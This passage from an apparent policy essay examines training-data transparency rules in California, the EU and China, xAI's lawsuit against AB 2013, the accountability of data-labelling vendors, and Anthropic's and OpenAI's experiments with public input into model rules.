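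California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013) does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that it has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state's attorney general would probably have to rely on a general law against unfair competition. The resulting disclosures give little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers in passing to information from "human trainers", and the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified specific datasets. Meta discloses that its labels may show such things as sentiment, safety or human ratings, but not what raters were told to prefer.

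China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear and workable labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. Regulators can demand that developers explain these rules.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lab name its vendor? | no | unclear | if a regulator asks about sources |
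| Must it disclose its labelling rules? | no | only the types of labels | yes, if a regulator asks |
| Who sees the answer? | the public | the public | the regulator |

The same Chinese measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The state therefore decides part of what counts as a good answer, and it can inspect the labelling rules to make sure labellers apply that standard. A vendor in China could be independent of every lab and still have no say on political questions.

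### The case against disclosure

Labs object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data transparency law, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The court refused to suspend the law and found the trade-secret claim too abstract, PPC Land reports. xAI has appealed, according to the privacy association IAPP. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

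Sokhansanj doubts that xAI can show the law takes anything valuable, since OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty. But that was because the summaries reveal very little. A law requiring labs to publish their rubrics would be far more useful to the public, but it would also give xAI a much stronger case.

The objection has some merit for data vendors in particular, because publishing current specifications would expose information that vendors work to keep confidential between customers. Delaying publication would help, since a two-year-old rubric reveals little about next year's model. Disclosing the specifications to a regulator instead of the public would also help. Sokhansanj points out that another Californian law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. China shows the risk of relying on a regulator alone,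 since an authority that can read the labelling rules in private can also press for changes without the public knowing.

If labs published lists of their vendors, they would help readers interpret those vendors' leaderboards, and they would reveal less than by publishing rubrics. The lists could still hint at a lab's plans, because a contract with a firm that specialises in law suggests an interest in legal work. But reporters have already identified many of the large vendors' customers, so labs would lose little by confirming those names after a year's delay.

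### Who would hold the vendor to account?

Vendors that could override their customers' specifications would hold a power that nobody gave them. If Surge AI could replace the labs' criteria with its own, the views of Edwin Chen, its majority owner, could affect several companies' models, and users would have no published document to hold him to. Users at least know the labs' names, and regulators can send the labs questions.

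Letting vendors override a lab's scoring rules would also make it harder to put things right. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish four responses to harm in an AI supply chain: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. They warn that responsibility becomes dispersed when many firms contribute to a system. If a shop's chatbot wrongly refuses a customer's refund, the shop can blame the lab, and if the lab's vendor was free to rewrite the scoring, the lab can truthfully reply that it never chose the rule. The customer might then have to pursue a company she has never heard of and has no contract with.

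This is a strong argument against letting vendors decide, but not against letting them object or refuse. A recorded objection leaves the lab responsible and makes its responsibility easier to prove. A refusal only stops the vendor from taking part. It can give the vendor control if no other firm can do the work, but labs that buy from several vendors are rarely in that position.

### Asking the public

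If the main objection is that a few companies choose the values that models are trained to follow, independent vendors would address it only indirectly. The labs could make themselves directly accountable to the public, and two of them have experimented with this.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a small model on it. The constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers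 on contested subjects, compared their views with its Model Spec, and revised the Spec to reflect some of those views.

Both experiments gave the public a way to influence a lab's written rules, which no vendor can offer. But each company decided which suggestions to accept, and 1,000 volunteers have no way to make a company adopt theirs. The rules were also general, and a principle about honesty doesn't determine how many points a medical rubric should give for a warning.

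A lab could also ask the public to judge such conflicts. If 1,000 people each judged 200 of them at a dollar a judgement, it would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading lab spends on data. Someone would still have to choose the 200 conflicts and decide whether patients' votes should count for more than other people's. Data vendors already have the staff to run such a panel, but if the lab wrote the questions and could discard the answers, the vendor would be filling another order for custom data and would be no more independent than before.
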